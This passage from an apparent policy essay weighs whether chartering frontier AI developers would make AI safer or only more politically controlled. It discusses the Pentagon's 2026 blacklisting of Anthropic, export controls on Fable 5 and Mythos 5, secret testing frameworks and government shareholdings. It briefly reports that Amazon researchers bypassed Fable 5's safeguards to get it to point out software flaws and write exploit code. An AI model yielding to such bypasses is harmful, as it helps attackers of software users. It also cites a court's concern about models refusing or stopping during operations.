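| Separation of infrastructure and models | Low to medium | The Court upheld the utility break-ups of the 1940s, but a rushed sale would invite a takings claim |
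| Shutdown order | Low in a real emergency; very high as a response to what a model says | The hearing can follow the order if the danger is urgent |
| Protecting the regulator's members from dismissal | Very high | *Slaughter* forbids it for officials who enforce the law against companies |

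## Safer, or only more politically controlled?

A charter law could survive every court challenge without making AI safer. Supporters expect it to make developers more careful, while critics expect it to give politicians power over the companies and achieve little else. Testing either prediction requires precise definitions of safety and political control.

A regime makes developers safer if they release fewer dangerous models, do more safety work and hide fewer problems than they do now. It increases political control if officials can more easily steer a company for ends outside its legal mandate. One sign of political control would be officials treating two developers differently when their test results are the same.

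A regulatory regime can increase both safety and political control. An official who blocks a critic's dangerous model but lets a friend release an equally dangerous one makes the public somewhat safer, but also teaches every developer to stay on good terms with the government.

### Competition, weakened promises and penalties

The argument for a charter assumes that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety, that they break their voluntary promises under that pressure, and that only a power to withdraw their right to operate can change this.

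*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety report. The next month OpenAI changed its policy so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited their rivals as a reason for the changes, which supports the first premise as well as the second.

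A weaker safety promise does not necessarily mean weaker safety practices. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that, in the month before it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards against hacking. But nothing required the company to do so, and it could move those staff to other work for the next launch.

The third premise is the weakest. A penalty deters a developer when

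*p × L > G*

where *G* is what the developer gains by breaking a rule, *L* is what the penalty costs it, and *p* is the chance that it has to pay. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping two months of tests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would not deter the developer even if punishment were certain. A six-month ban on selling the model, costing $5 billion, would deter it if the chance of a ban were above 10 per cent. Closing a company worth $500 billion would deter it at a chance of just 0.1 per cent, but officials hesitate to close a company that many people depend on, so the real chance might be lower than that.

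The power to stop one model could probably provide most of the safety benefit of the power to dissolve its developer. ARI asks for a defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a deployment in the most serious cases, which does not require the power to dissolve the developer.

### Officials race too

Critics of a charter reply that officials face temptations too. On 5 June 2026, three days after ordering a voluntary testing programme for frontier models, President Trump told the national security agencies to speed up their own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agencies are to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. An agency eager to use a model is poorly placed to judge whether to delay it. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive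 details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, so government testing carries its own safety risk.

The power to block releases or renew charters would let officials extract favours from developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that such demands could serve the public at first but later restrict speech.

A further objection is that one licensed developer is easier to take over than several. If each developer had a 30 per cent chance of refusing an improper order, a single developer would comply 70 per cent of the time. Five developers deciding independently would all comply only 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, of the time. Having several developers therefore helps to block an order that works only if everyone obeys, such as removing a fact or an opinion from every chatbot. It gives much less protection when the government needs just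 one willing supplier, for example to run a surveillance system. Having more developers also increases racing, so the structure that best resists political control may be worse for safety.

Nick Bostrom's argument for a private AGI company under government regulation similarly depends on the company and the government each being able to veto the other. A dangerous or abusive project then has to get past both. This works only while each side can really refuse. A charter that gave presidential appointees a board majority would merge the two vetoes into one, as would a government threat strong enough to make the company agree to anything.

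### Soft nationalization

Writers on AI policy use the term soft nationalization for the ways a government can take over many of a company's decisions without buying or seizing it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes three stages. Officials first use reporting and testing to see what the company is doing. Next they require permission for certain training runs or releases. Finally they draw the company into classified work and set priorities for its chips and computing power. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if these stages failed or a crisis struck. The essay predicts that the leading developers will stay in private hands but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure.

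Seizing an AGI developer would be awkward because the government would have to compensate shareholders, and Google's AI division is hard to separate from the rest of the company. It would also be unnecessary for most purposes, since an official who can decide when a model goes on sale already has much of the control that ownership would bring. Even so, the Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

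Adam Thierer uses the term more broadly, to include equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that markets make these choices better by trial and error. He would rely on broad taxes and generally applicable rules. This is a good argument against government ownership, and it also counts against a charter that dictates a company's business lines. It is weaker against safety testing, because trial and error is a bad way to find out whether a model can help start an epidemic.

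### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

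Wiblin observes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract, which most people would have accepted. Instead, it gave Anthropic a label that the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also reflected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That makes it harder to explain the treatment of Anthropic by military need alone. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that OpenAI's limits followed existing law and policy and did not give the company a veto.

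The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. That ruling left in place restrictions on using Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was considering a further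 appeal.

The judges differed over how much evidence an official needs before distrusting a model. Government lawyers had told Lin that AI models are too vast and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect as it would a piece of hardware. Lin saw no specific reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model. The appeals court worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That reasoning would allow an official to distrust almost any model that sometimes refuses a request.

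The Pentagon's worry was about military reliability, and none of its measures made a dangerous release less likely. If anything, developers learned from them that keeping a safeguard can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and co-wrote the case for regulating AI companies rather than models, saw the affair as a "death rattle of the old republic", according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*.

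Wiblin admits some discomfort here, because people who worry about AI risk had spent years saying that private companies should not control frontier AI alone. Their two positions are consistent as long as oversight means stopping dangerous releases rather than making a developer do whatever officials ask. Under a charter, a dispute over a $200 million contract could have become a dispute over the company's right to exist.

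### Export controls, GPT-5.6 and a secret framework

The June order against Anthropic had a stated security reason. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

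Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it point out software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and all of those it tried could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear and transparent process set by statute.

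The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with the testing and a share of its computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). That standard is much looser than safety and could cover almost any demand.

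The order probably made Fable 5 slightly safer and certainly gave officials more influence over its developer. Most of the public evidence that the danger was small comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published nothing to contradict it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the motive. Ball, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". (Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.) Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the same complaint and adds that the decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon's role is also awkward because it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and a regulator without published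 criteria has no good way to tell a rival's honest warning from a self-serving one.

OpenAI was next. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Sam Altman said the government had asked for this. The list was secret, and nobody could apply to join it. *Axios* reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, calling the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Still, the government treated Anthropic's main rival in a broadly similar way, which is some evidence that the June order was not just a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

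Trump's executive order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal journal, notes that the President could not have created one without authority from Congress. In the order, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with outside partners, and left officials to decide which models it covered. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, argues that this amounted to compulsory licensing with requirements that nobody, including the administration, knew.

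Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still secret in mid-October, and *The Information* reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the White House could, for example, use this secrecy to give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats without outsiders knowing. No evidence suggests that this has happened, and the think tank accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos for legitimate reasons.

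The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading companies signed on 29 September, is more public. In December Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This could add safety work. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. The commitments are also voluntary and were made to a President, and a later President could ignore them.

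| Federal action in 2026 | Stated reason | What the government made public | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | Anthropic's limits on military use | The order | Blocked by a judge |
| Two supply-chain designations of Anthropic | Reliability in military operations | Arguments in court | One struck down, one upheld |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | No test results or criteria | Lifted after 18 days |
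| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Security concerns | Neither criteria nor the list of users | General release cleared in July |
| Testing framework for frontier models | Hacking risks | Only the executive order behind it | Text still secret |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Safety and internal controls | The commitments and deadlines | First deadline on 31 December |

All of this happened without a charter, so opponents of chartering cannot assume that rejecting it would keep politicians out of the industry. A charter might not replace these informal methods either, because the government would still have its export controls and purchasing power. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that federal contracts alone could make the testing framework compulsory for any developer that wants government customers.

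### When the regulator owns shares

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring half of the shares in large AI companies to a public fund, which would make the government by far the industry's biggest owner. OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes very early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of the company, in the hope that other developers would do the same. Households might benefit through investment accounts. Two investors raised more cynical objections, and one told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration, which was then deciding when OpenAI could release its best models widely.

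The government would then have a financial interest in its own safety decisions. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and a recall cut its value by 10 per cent, a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion and a 50 per cent stake $50 billion. The government already has a milder version of this conflict, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent. A shareholding is worse because everyone can see its price each day, and because it may give the government more to gain from one developer than from its rivals. The government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel rose in value by nearly 400 per cent in less than a year, and a politician would not want to put such a gain at risk.

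There is also a safety argument for public ownership. Private shareholders lose little when a model harms strangers, whereas the public would both own the shares and suffer the harm. A fund acting for everyone should therefore have more reason for caution than an ordinary investor. But the Tennessee Valley Authority's ash spill suggests that managers do not reliably act with this caution, and a falling share price is much easier to notice than a disaster that never happened.

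Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the fund equal, nonvoting stakes in all large developers and requiring its trustees to be independent of the safety agency. Equal stakes would remove the reason to favour one company, though the government would still gain from weak rules for all of them. A tax would share the profits without giving the government shareholder votes or a portfolio to protect. According to Axios, either OpenAI's plan or a similar deal with other developers would probably need an act of Congress, so lawmakers could set such terms then.

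### Which safeguard answers which threat

Critics and developers have proposed several limits on the government's power over releases. Each addresses a different way of abusing it.

| Safeguard | Threat it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism and demands unrelated to safety | They become outdated, and developers can tune models to pass |
| Written reasons | Hidden motives and factual mistakes | Some evidence of danger has to stay secret |
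| Quick court review | Punishment of critics | Judges often defer to officials on national security |
| Fixed terms for officials | Pressure from the White House | The President can now dismiss most regulators anyway |
| Independent funding | Industry pressure through congressional budget committees | An agency that lives on developers' fees may want them to grow |

Published criteria would have made the most difference in June. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that rates a method of bypassing safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored very low on added ability. Companies should not write their own rules, but an agency could adopt a version of the scale, test models itself and publish the score that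 would justify a suspension.

The export controls ended after 18 days, while Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon took six months. A temporary injunction came in about one month, which is still a long time for a company whose main product is off the market. A suspension that lapsed after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it would let officials act at once in an emergency and then make them show their evidence. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction, but that would be slower, and the President could veto the override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for model weights, even though courts have not decided whether weights are speech. Those protections would help most against a demand to change the opinions a model expresses.

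Congress would also have to decide which powers the safeguards cover. If they applied only to a charter agency, an official who could not meet the agency's standard of proof could ask the Commerce Department for an export order instead. The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and court review for any federal restriction on a model, whichever law the government used.
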